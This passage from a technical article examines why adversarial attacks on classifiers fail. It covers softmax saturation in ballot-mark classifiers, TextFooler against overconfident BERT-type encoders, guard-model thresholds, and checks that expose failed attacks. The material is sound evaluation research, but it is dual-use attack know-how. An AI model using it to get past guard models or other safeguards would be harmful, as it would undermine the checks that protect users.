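| VGG-16, larger | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
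| | Logit loss | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, smaller | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit loss | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, larger | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Logit loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For ResNet-20 trained on the larger dataset, robust accuracy measured with cross-entropy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the attacker is allowed larger changes. True robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows. An altered image within 4 levels of the original is also within 16 levels, so every attack that succeeds at the smaller limit also counts at the larger one. The 64.7% figure is therefore at least 47.9 points too high, and an evaluator could have known this without trying a second loss.

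At a limit of 255, the attacker can set each pixel to any value from black to white, and so can replace a filled bubble with an image that the classifier labels blank, or a blank one with an image that it labels marked. Both kinds of image exist for any classifier that gets some marks and some blanks right, so its true robust accuracy at this limit is exactly 0. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack missed adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies similar reasoning at half this limit, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and infers gradient masking in a defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy.

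The counts of zero gradients predict most of the accuracy that cross-entropy leaves at the limit of 255:

| Model, training set | Zero gradient at first step | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, either | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, smaller | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, larger | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20, smaller | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, larger | 17.9% | 64.4% |

In the last row, Auto-PGD failed on many images that had a nonzero gradient at the start. Plain PGD left 16.6% accuracy on this network at every limit from 4 to 255, close to the 17.9% of images with zero gradients. It apparently fooled the network on almost every image with a nonzero gradient and left the rest unchanged. Auto-PGD's first steps grow with the limit, so at large limits they may have moved some images into a region where the gradient is zero. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test this, but they point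 out that random starts don't always help, because the gradient can become zero again after the first step.

They also report that FGSM on cross-entropy lowered the accuracy of ResNet-20 trained on the smaller dataset to 50% at a limit of 64 and to 0% at 255. Yet all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient on this network, so FGSM should have left them unchanged. At all six limits, the FGSM accuracies are within 0.3 points of those for Auto-PGD with the logit loss. The FGSM run evidently had nonzero gradients, perhaps because it used the logit loss by mistake.

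Mahmood and colleagues altered blank bubbles by up to 16 levels, and all six models trained on the larger dataset scored 0% accuracy on the digital versions. When the researchers printed and scanned the altered bubbles, accuracy ranged from 0% for the SVM to 100% for SimpleCNN and VGG-16.

### Earlier failures without a defence

Mahmood and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence. Earlier papers gave them some reason to think so. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines gradient masking as an effect of a defence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) assumes that an attack following the gradient of an undefended model "will surely find an adversarial example".

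The claim is too broad, however. Goodfellow (2018) had already warned in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that masking can be unintentional and that saturated units can cause a gradient to round to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, documented a case in networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, a restriction that saves memory and computing time. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced one such network's accuracy to 26.98%, or to 17.91% with 20 random starts, while an ordinary network of the same design fell to 0%. Adversarial examples built on the ordinary network fooled the binary one more often than a direct attack did.

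Gupta and Ajanthan traced the failure partly to softmax outputs that put all the probability on one class. They rescaled the logits before computing the loss, and PGD then reduced accuracy to 0% on all five binary networks they tested on CIFAR-10. Since this form of PGD ignores the size of the derivatives, they concluded that rescaling had made some zero derivatives nonzero.

Binary networks may be unusual, and some researchers had credited them with extra robustness, but their purpose is to save resources. Lee and Chandrakasan had also found that near-zero losses weakened attacks on eight ordinary networks. Mahmood and colleagues have a better case for the narrower claim that they found full-precision networks with standard training whose gradients were exactly zero across a whole test sample.

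Ballot classifiers don't always fail this way. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (March 2026), Kamal, Eada and colleagues, a group that included three of the same researchers, trained new models on a dataset with more realistic stray marks, such as ticks, crosses and pen rests. With cross-entropy and a limit of 255, Auto-PGD now reduced both ResNet-20 networks to 0% accuracy. Of the six models for which they report this test, only a CaiT kept any accuracy (1.7%), whereas both CaiTs had fallen to 0% in 2025.

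Kamal and colleagues trained the new ResNet-20 networks with a small penalty on large weights and with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. Either change could have kept the logits smaller. They also tuned the attack at length, which may account for part of the improvement. Because of the remaining 1.7%, they used the two-class logit loss for their main experiments. With that loss, Auto-PGD brought every model to 0% at the limit of 255.

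## Text classifiers that look robust because they are overconfident

Saturation left gradient-based attacks on the ballot classifiers with a zero gradient, but it can also defeat attacks that never compute one. Many attacks on text classifiers don't use gradients, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. The attacker instead replaces whole words, guided by how the classifier's probabilities change. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that overconfidence can make these changes almost useless as a guide.

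### How TextFooler chooses words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that submits texts to a classifier and receives class probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the true class falls. A larger fall makes the word more important. (If the deletion changes the label, the rise in the new label's probability counts too.)
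2. Discard common words such as "the" and "when", and take the others in order of importance.
3. For the current word, find up to 50 near-synonyms. Keep those that have the same part of speech and leave the meaning of the text close to the original, as measured by a separate language model.
4. Try each one. If any of them changes the label, return the altered text that is closest in meaning to the original.
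5. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the true class's probability most and go on to the next word. If no replacement lowers it, leave the word alone.

TextFooler lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews of about 20 words. It changed about one word in six and queried BERT an average of 166 times per review.

Steps 1 and 5 compare probabilities that may differ only slightly. Suppose a two-class network correctly labels a review as negative with a logit gap of 6, and deleting any one of three words reduces the gap. The last three columns show how far the 32-bit probability of "negative" falls at different temperatures.

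| Deleted word | Gap after deletion | Fall at T = 1 | at T = 0.1 | at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 2 | 0.117 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "never" | 4 | 0.016 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| "plot" | 5.95 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 0.1, the original gap becomes 60 and the other three become 20, 40 and 59.5. All four exceed 16.6, so the probability of "negative" is exactly 1 in each case. The three words tie for importance, and step 5 gives no basis for keeping any replacement. TextFooler can then succeed only if a single substitution changes the label or brings the gap below 16.6.

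At T = 1,000,000, every probability is within 0.000002 of one half. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding preserves the two larger differences but removes the smallest. Extreme underconfidence therefore makes the ranking less precise without removing it entirely, which extreme overconfidence can do.

With two classes and exact arithmetic, temperature would have no effect on TextFooler. The true class's probability always rises with the logit gap, so the words would keep their order however small the differences in probability became. With more classes, changing the temperature can also reorder the words, because it changes how much each wrong class counts.

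TextAttack, the software library that Raina and colleagues used, converts logits to probabilities before passing them to the attack, so the attack receives only the rounded values. An attack that ranked words by the logit gap would avoid this problem. With two classes, ranking by the wrong class's probability would also work for most saturated inputs, because that probability stays above zero up to a logit gap of about 103.

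### DeBERTa on film reviews

Raina and colleagues ran their main experiments on DeBERTa, a network of the type called an encoder, which reads a text and returns one score per class. They trained it on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with about 8,500 reviews for training and 1,070 for testing. Besides TextFooler, they used three other attacks:

- PWWS also replaces words with synonyms. According to *Semantic Stealth* (2024), it picks the synonym that changes the classifier's probability most.
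- BAE replaces words with suggestions from BERT, which predicts what could fill a gap in the text.
- DeepWordBug changes individual characters. (Raina and colleagues list it as a white-box attack, but its inventors presented it as black-box.)

Lowering the trained network's temperature made it overconfident. A second overconfident network came from DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training developed for images. For the "calibrated" rows below, the attack ran on a copy of the network whose logits were divided by a more suitable temperature. The confidence column gives average confidence on unaltered reviews, and the other columns give accuracy.

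| Network | Confidence | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Low temperature | 99.98% | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Low temperature, calibrated | – | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 87.9% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi-AT, calibrated | – | 87.9% | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

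The first two networks have the same true robust accuracy, but lowering the temperature cut TextFooler's success rate from 80% to 39%. Four established kinds of adversarial training changed accuracy under TextFooler by between −2.7 and +4.5 points. An evaluator who relied on the uncalibrated figures would have judged the temperature change far more effective than any of these training methods.

Raina and colleagues say the attacks fail because extreme confidence makes their signal noisy. They compared how TextFooler and PWWS each ranked the words of each review on the ordinary network and on the low-temperature one. The average rank correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. TextFooler's two rankings would have been identical in exact arithmetic, so its low correlation points to rounding.

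BAE lost much less of its power than the other attacks. It may depend less on the ranking, because BERT's suggestions fit the sentence without having to be synonyms. A single replacement can turn "good" into "bad" and change the predicted label, which the attack can detect however confident the classifier is.

The size of the effect varied with the task. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8% on AGNews, a set of news articles labelled with four topics, but only from 5.8% to 16.6% on a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. On Rotten Tomatoes, two other encoders, RoBERTa and BERT, gained 37 and 25 points respectively.

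### Overconfidence from gradient normalisation

DDi-AT became overconfident without anyone setting a low temperature. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the parameter gradient to length 1 before every training update. When they replaced normalisation with gradient clipping, which shortens only the gradients that are too long, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 97.16%. Adding normalisation to ordinary training raised confidence from 97.08% to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%, but calibration brought that accuracy back down to 18.8%.

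A likely reason is that normalisation enlarges the small gradients from batches of reviews the network already labels correctly, making them as long as the gradients from batches full of mistakes. Batches without mistakes then influence training much more, and they mostly push the logits further apart.

PGD-based adversarial training shows how this could mislead a researcher. Without normalisation, it left 19.9% accuracy under TextFooler. With normalisation, it left 58.0%, which fell to 17.7% after calibration. (Raina and colleagues report the same pattern for ASCC, another training method. But its calibrated results match those of ASCC without normalisation to the last digit under all four attacks. Two separately trained sets of networks would hardly do that, so one row may be a copy of the other.)

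### Choosing a temperature for the attack

The simpler repair is the calibration method of Guo and colleagues. The evaluator finds the temperature that minimizes average cross-entropy loss on labelled validation examples not used in training or testing. The attack then uses the logits divided by that temperature. Raina and colleagues fitted the temperature by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps.

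Their other repair searches for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. It first runs DeepWordBug on the validation examples at temperatures of 1 and 10 to see which direction strengthens the attack, then narrows the range with up to ten rounds of a standard search method. The search assumes that robust accuracy falls and then rises as the temperature increases, which roughly matched their measurements.

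Calibration was enough for the overconfident networks but failed on an underconfident one, which Raina and colleagues made by dividing the ordinary network's logits by a very large number. The table shows the underconfident network's accuracy under each attack.

| Repair | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Calibration | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
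| Temperature search | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Raina and colleagues point out that an overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, while an underconfident one needs a temperature between 0 and 1, which is a narrower range for gradient descent to find. The loss is also almost flat where the search begins. The network's average confidence was 50.00007%, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.000003, so restoring ordinary confidence would take a temperature of about a millionth. Starting from 1, one step of plain gradient descent at their learning rate would change the temperature by only about a hundred-millionth. The attempted calibration lowered average confidence to 50.00004%, even further from the network's 89% accuracy. Fitting the logarithm of the temperature would probably have worked better and wouldn't have required any attacks.

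Underconfidence had a modest effect on Rotten Tomatoes, but on AGNews it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%. An evaluator therefore can't ignore underconfidence just because the network isn't saturated.

Raina and colleagues recommend calibration as a minimum step in every robustness evaluation. The temperature search is much slower than calibration, and an online service might notice and block its many similar queries. Both methods need the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. If a service returns only 1 and 0, nobody can tell whether the gap between the logits was 200 or 2,000. Saturation may therefore hinder an outside attacker who relies on probabilities, but an evaluator who has the network can always rescale its logits.

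### Why the rescaled network's errors count

Since temperature doesn't affect the predicted label, both networks give each altered review the same label. Raina and colleagues nevertheless tested every altered review on the original network, and the calibrated accuracies come from that test.

For guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that rescaling the logits doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, a guard model might flag a text at a probability of 0.95 but let it through after rescaling, even though "unsafe" still has the higher logit. For such a system, the evaluator has to apply the original threshold to the original probabilities.

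Raina and colleagues also tried a form of Platt scaling, which adjusts each class separately and so can change the predicted label. With this method, the underconfident network had 70.3% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 21.0% without any correction. The low-temperature network averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 18 points between training runs.

Testing DDi-AT on reviews altered to fool the ordinary network also exposed less of its weakness than calibration did. When Raina and colleagues used TextFooler to create such reviews, DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 18.4% under the calibrated attack.

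### Training at a temperature of 200

Raina and colleagues also trained networks with the logits divided by 200 and removed the division after training. This resembles defensive distillation without the soft labels, and it also produces very large logits. Before calibration, the network kept 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler. Calibration reduced this to 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a network trained the same way at a temperature of 1. About four fifths of the apparent 37.8-point gain was therefore false, leaving a gain of 8 points.

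The gains that remained were 3 points under BAE, 10 under PWWS and 14 under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 1 point. The results varied considerably between the three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 4.7 points.

Changing the temperature during training, unlike changing it afterwards, can change a network's decisions. It affects how much each example and each wrong class contribute to the updates, so the network learns different weights. Those weights could make the network more robust, and calibration would not undo that gain.

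Raina and colleagues suggest that the larger distance between the logits makes the label harder to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because lowering the temperature of a trained network increases this distance without any benefit. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

The benefit also depended on the data. On the full AGNews training set, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only about a tenth of the training examples, the same change raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. On the emotion dataset, the change made practically no difference.

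A later study of images shows what can happen without calibration. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks at temperatures up to 100 and attacked them at a temperature of 1. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% for the ordinary network to 94.29% for the one trained at 100, whose accuracy without an attack was 95.05%. They write that attacking at a temperature of 1 leaves the gradients "not attenuated", but that temperature saturates the softmax of a network trained at 100.

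Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness doesn't extend to targeted attacks. A Carlini–Wagner attack lowered accuracy to 37.32%. Even that figure may be much too high, because the same attack left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, which PGD had reduced to zero.

### Generative language models

Raina and colleagues attacked only encoders trained for classification. They chose encoders partly because these classified at least as well as a much larger generative model, which writes its answer as text. On Rotten Tomatoes, DeBERTa classified 88.96% of reviews correctly, and Mistral-7B, given five examples, classified 88.92% correctly. Raina and colleagues called for tests on generative models.

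Such models can be overconfident too. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) took confidences directly from the logits of Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-choice questions about latitude and found a best-fitting temperature of 3.3. That temperature alone doesn't imply saturation. Calibration would shrink a logit gap of 10 to about 3, but 32-bit arithmetic can represent the probabilities accurately at either gap.

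Recent attacks often work without logits, because many commercial services don't reveal them. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for several guesses and a verbal confidence in each, from "Lowest" to "Highest". The attack combined these into a score and kept the word substitutions that lowered it. It succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, than an earlier attack that used only the labels. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) adapted TextFooler similarly, and its full set of attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers.

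Neither study tested the effect of extreme logits. Softmax rounding doesn't directly limit the confidence a model states in words, but a model that always answered "Highest" would give the attacker an equally flat signal.

A failed substitution attack on a generative model is hard to interpret. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5 and call the model remarkably resilient. But Flan-T5 answered only 35% of the unaltered inputs correctly, and they didn't check whether its scores gave the attack a usable signal. They also call RoBERTa resilient, based on only seven attempted attacks.

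Such failures may also have causes other than saturation. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym substitutions and similar edits "barely move" Jev, a model trained to make calibrated decisions. No published study appears to have repeated Raina and colleagues' temperature experiment on a generative model, so it is unknown how often overconfidence protects these models from score-based attacks.

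## Checks that reveal a failed attack

Several inexpensive checks can expose a failed attack. Some look for numerical errors in softmax, and others work whatever has made the gradient useless.

### Checks on softmax

The most direct check is to count the images whose input gradient is exactly zero at every pixel. Repeating the count at later steps of the attack is useful because a gradient can start out nonzero and vanish after the first step. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, tracks the length of the gradient during 200 steps of PGD on a distilled MNIST network. The network still labels all three test images correctly when PGD uses cross-entropy, but mislabels all three when PGD uses the logit difference. It also mislabels all three when PGD builds the images on the network whose soft labels were used to train the distilled one.

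A gradient can lose only its true-class term, as happened with SimpleCNN on blank ballot bubbles, and counting zeros doesn't detect this. An evaluator can detect it by also checking whether the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is exactly zero.

Another way to test for the same error is to rerun the attack with the logits divided by several constants, or with cross-entropy replaced by the logit difference or DLR, and compare the accuracies. Large differences mean that at least one of the attacks failed. But the accuracies can also agree because every version failed. In the network that Brendel and Bethge trained with saturated sigmoid units, the gradient vanished inside the hidden layers, where changes to the logits or the loss can't restore it.

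Running the whole network in 64-bit arithmetic keeps the gradient nonzero at larger logit gaps. If robust accuracy then drops clearly, numerical error was probably causing the attack to miss adversarial examples. If it doesn't drop, the gaps may be too large even for 64-bit numbers, as in the CIFAR-10 defence with gaps in the thousands.

### Checks that work for any cause

Accuracy must fall to zero when the attacker can set every pixel freely, and this check alone would have exposed the failed attacks on the ballot classifiers. Passing it is weaker evidence that an attack works at the small perturbation limits evaluators usually care about, where adversarial examples are rarer and harder to find.

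A gradient-free attack should normally do worse than one that uses the gradient. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also recommend trying an attack that sees only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack, which searches along the decision boundary for a misclassified image closer to the original. Saturation can flatten the probabilities that other gradient-free attacks rely on, but it can't interfere with an attack that uses only the label. However, black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and classifiers that behave randomly tend to defeat gradient-free attacks.

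Carlini and colleagues suggest that the substitute network in a transfer attack be as similar as possible to the defended network and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, the original network is a good substitute. The attack should look for images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, because these are more likely to fool the defended network too. If they do so where a direct attack failed, the direct attack missed adversarial examples. A failed transfer attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because many adversarial examples don't transfer.

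### The 2018 signs and the 2019 guidelines

Several of these checks come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine masked their gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper lists five signs of masked gradients, but an exactly zero gradient doesn't produce all of them:

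| Sign | With a zero gradient |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | Absent: FGSM and PGD both leave the image unchanged |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Present if the black-box attack is strong enough |
| An attack without a limit sometimes fails | Present |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | Usually absent, because small random changes rarely fool a classifier |
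| A larger limit doesn't increase the success rate | Present |

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not fit every case, but researchers still use them. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence for similar properties. Adversarially trained models also need such tests, because even the established TRADES method can mask gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing.

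In 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a long checklist for evaluators, which includes designing attacks for the specific defence, plotting accuracy against the permitted change to the input, and releasing code and models. In the first item they warn readers not to follow the list mindlessly, and they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences would satisfy every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, among the strongest defences then known, failed some of them.

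Softmax saturation shows why the warning was needed. One item recommends doubling the number of steps to confirm that the attack has converged, but an attack with a zero gradient passes this check because it returns the same image after 100 steps as after 200. The six PGD variants that left identical accuracy on the saturated CIFAR-10 network would have looked converged.

### Indicators of attack failure

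Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point out that researchers later found flawed evaluations of 13 defences published after the guidelines. They blame the difficulty of applying the advice, and propose six indicators that software can compute for each image:

| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero at every pixel, or computing it causes an error |
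| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools the substitute network but not the real one |
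| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, since either problem would make a full run pointless, and checks the next three afterwards. If those three reveal no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it on ten images without a limit on the size of the perturbation. Each indicator has a suggested repair, such as more steps or a different loss, but some repairs require a person to work out how the defence interferes with the attack.

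Pintor and colleagues tested this procedure on defences whose published evaluations were mostly known to be wrong, using 100 images for each. Defensive distillation gave these results:

| Attack on the distilled network | Robust accuracy | Indicators triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 99% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained attack failure |
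| Original, using logits | 1% | None |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 0% | None |

The distilled network did not trigger the "Incomplete optimisation" check, for the same reason that doubling the steps would not have helped. The "Unavailable gradients" check would miss a saturated network whose gradient has lost only its true-class term. The evaluator would then have to rely on the attack without a limit, which might still succeed if its steps lead to images with smaller logit gaps.

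Two other defences show that changing the loss doesn't always strengthen an attack. One adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. When an image is unlike the training data, all its class scores become nearly equal, so the denominator of DLR is close to zero and the loss stops being useful. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with DLR but to 2% with cross-entropy. The other defence uses a detector to reject suspicious images. Its original evaluation used PGD steps proportional to the gradient, which was very small, and only reduced accuracy to 77%. Normalising the gradient and running 100 steps instead of 50 reduced it to 1%, while Auto-PGD with DLR reduced it to only 68% because it couldn't evade the detector.

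Pintor and colleagues also attacked six well-regarded robust classifiers. For each one, Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of ten images, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. These failures show that the attack can get stuck, but not how many adversarial examples it missed within the usual limit of 8 levels out of 255, so the published accuracies could still be nearly right. Pintor and colleagues are more cautious when no indicator is triggered, noting that a stronger attack may still exist.

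### A model with a guaranteed adversarial example

The 2019 guidelines suggested trying out new attacks on models built to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed this into a test that keeps most of the defended network intact. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Generate random variations of the image. Some lie well inside the permitted limit, and at least one lies exactly on it.
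2. Run them through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge", until it separates the two groups perfectly. The original image belongs to "inside", so every edge variation is now an adversarial example.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
5. Run the original attack on this modified network.

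The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Since one always exists, a good attack should score close to 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack has steps. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be useful for judging the attack.

Without step 4, the new layer could produce moderate logits, and a cross-entropy attack that fails on the saturated original might pass the test. Step 4 should make the modified version of a distilled network saturated too, so the attack should fail. This is a prediction, because Zimmermann and colleagues didn't include defensive distillation among their cases. The two-class design rules out DLR, so an evaluator who relied on that loss can't run the attack unchanged.

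Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two:

- **Sarkar and colleagues' training method.** The original attack scored 0.04. Its code let the network's normalisation layers keep updating during the attack, which changed the network's behaviour. With those layers frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
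- **Yang and colleagues' detector.** The original attack targeted the classifier but ignored the detector. It scored 0.26 when it had to find an undetected example and 0.63 when it had to find a detected one. An attack aimed at both parts scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One attack was designed to push images away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the modified network never makes mistakes on unaltered images. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

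An attack with a failing score can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also scored below 0.95. They disproved the original claims, but an even better attack may exist.

### A defence that defeats AutoAttack

AutoAttack is now a common way to follow the 2019 advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks, but a simple defence can defeat all of these attacks at once.

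Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-cleaning network, the "front end", before an existing classifier. They trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate, so it left images almost unchanged. They also built an ensemble of three such models that picks one at random for each query. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8 levels. In the middle rows, an image counts as misclassified if any attack up to that row succeeded.

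| Attack | One model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| All gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square Attack added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Examples built without the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Square Attack shows that the single model is vulnerable but hardly affects the ensemble, whose scores change at random between queries. For randomised classifiers, AutoAttack prints a warning and suggests a version that contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues, who call this warning easy to miss, added Square Attack themselves.

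Softmax saturation doesn't explain these results. If it did, the targeted DLR and FAB attacks should have worked much better than cross-entropy, as they did on the saturated CIFAR-10 network. On the single front-end model, they improved on cross-entropy by only 0.2 points.

A second comparison suggests that the front end caused the attack to fail. On one of the undefended classifiers, a ResNet-152, PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy from 94% to 0%. With the front end attached, the same attack left accuracy at 92%. When Boytsov and colleagues skipped the front end while computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 0% again. This attack still used softmax and cross-entropy, so it would also have failed if softmax saturation were the cause.

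Boytsov and colleagues also recorded the gradients of ResNet-152 models with and without the front end. They found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the derivatives were smaller than 0.01, whereas saturation would make almost all of them tiny. They didn't record the ensemble's gradients, but its members use the same kind of front end. The gradient is evidently large enough but points in directions that don't help the attack. They don't explain why the front end has this effect when it changes the image so little.

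Raising the perturbation limit would have revealed that the attack was failing, because accuracy on the front-end models didn't reach zero even when the attacker could set every pixel freely.

### What each check can find

| Check | Failure caught | Failure missed |
|---|---|---|
| Count zero input gradients | Underflow in softmax, flat hidden layers | Nonzero gradients that point the wrong way |
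| Inspect the true-class derivative | Loss of the true-class term | Masking outside softmax |
| Rescale the logits | Softmax saturation | Masking in earlier layers |
| Compare several losses | Softmax saturation, weaknesses of one loss | Masking that affects every loss |
| Use 64-bit arithmetic | Numerical error at moderate logit gaps | Gaps too large for 64-bit numbers |
| Double the number of steps | An attack that stopped too early | Zero gradients |
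| Raise the limit to the maximum | An attack that gets stuck, whatever the cause | An attack that is weak only at small limits |
| Run a gradient-free attack | Masking anywhere in the network | Masking in a randomised classifier |
| Transfer examples from another model | Masking, including in randomised classifiers | Adversarial examples that don't transfer |
| Plant an adversarial example | An attack too weak for the defended network | Use of the wrong labels, tests that are too easy |

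### Errors in the attack's code

An evaluator can choose the right attack and still run a poor version of it. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last image it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It plotted robust accuracy against the permitted change for each implementation, then compared the area under that curve with the area for the best results from all the attacks combined. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy without an attack, and the combined attacks reduce it to zero at a limit of 10 levels. An attack that did nothing would leave an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the combined attacks leave an area of 3 and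 one implementation leaves 6, that implementation scores (9 − 6) / (9 − 3) = 50%.

With a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 using its original code but 26% using the version in the ART library. The ART version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes. It might have scored much higher if it had been allowed more.

The loss may have made an even larger difference on ImageNet. With a limit on the largest pixel change, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR. They didn't report the networks' logit gaps, so saturation is only one possible reason for the difference.

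AttackBench can therefore help an evaluator choose an implementation, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that is updated as new attacks appear. However, the scores are relative to the combined result of all the attacks in the collection. If every attack fails on a network, that result is wrong too, and a weak attack can still score close to 100%. The collection also contains no gradient-free attacks, which might expose such a failure.

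## ROC AUC when a classifier's accuracy collapses

An evaluator who reports the result of a successful attack as a ROC AUC can draw the wrong conclusion, because an attack can make a detector miss every case it should catch and leave the AUC anywhere from 0 to 1.

### Three AUCs from one set of scores

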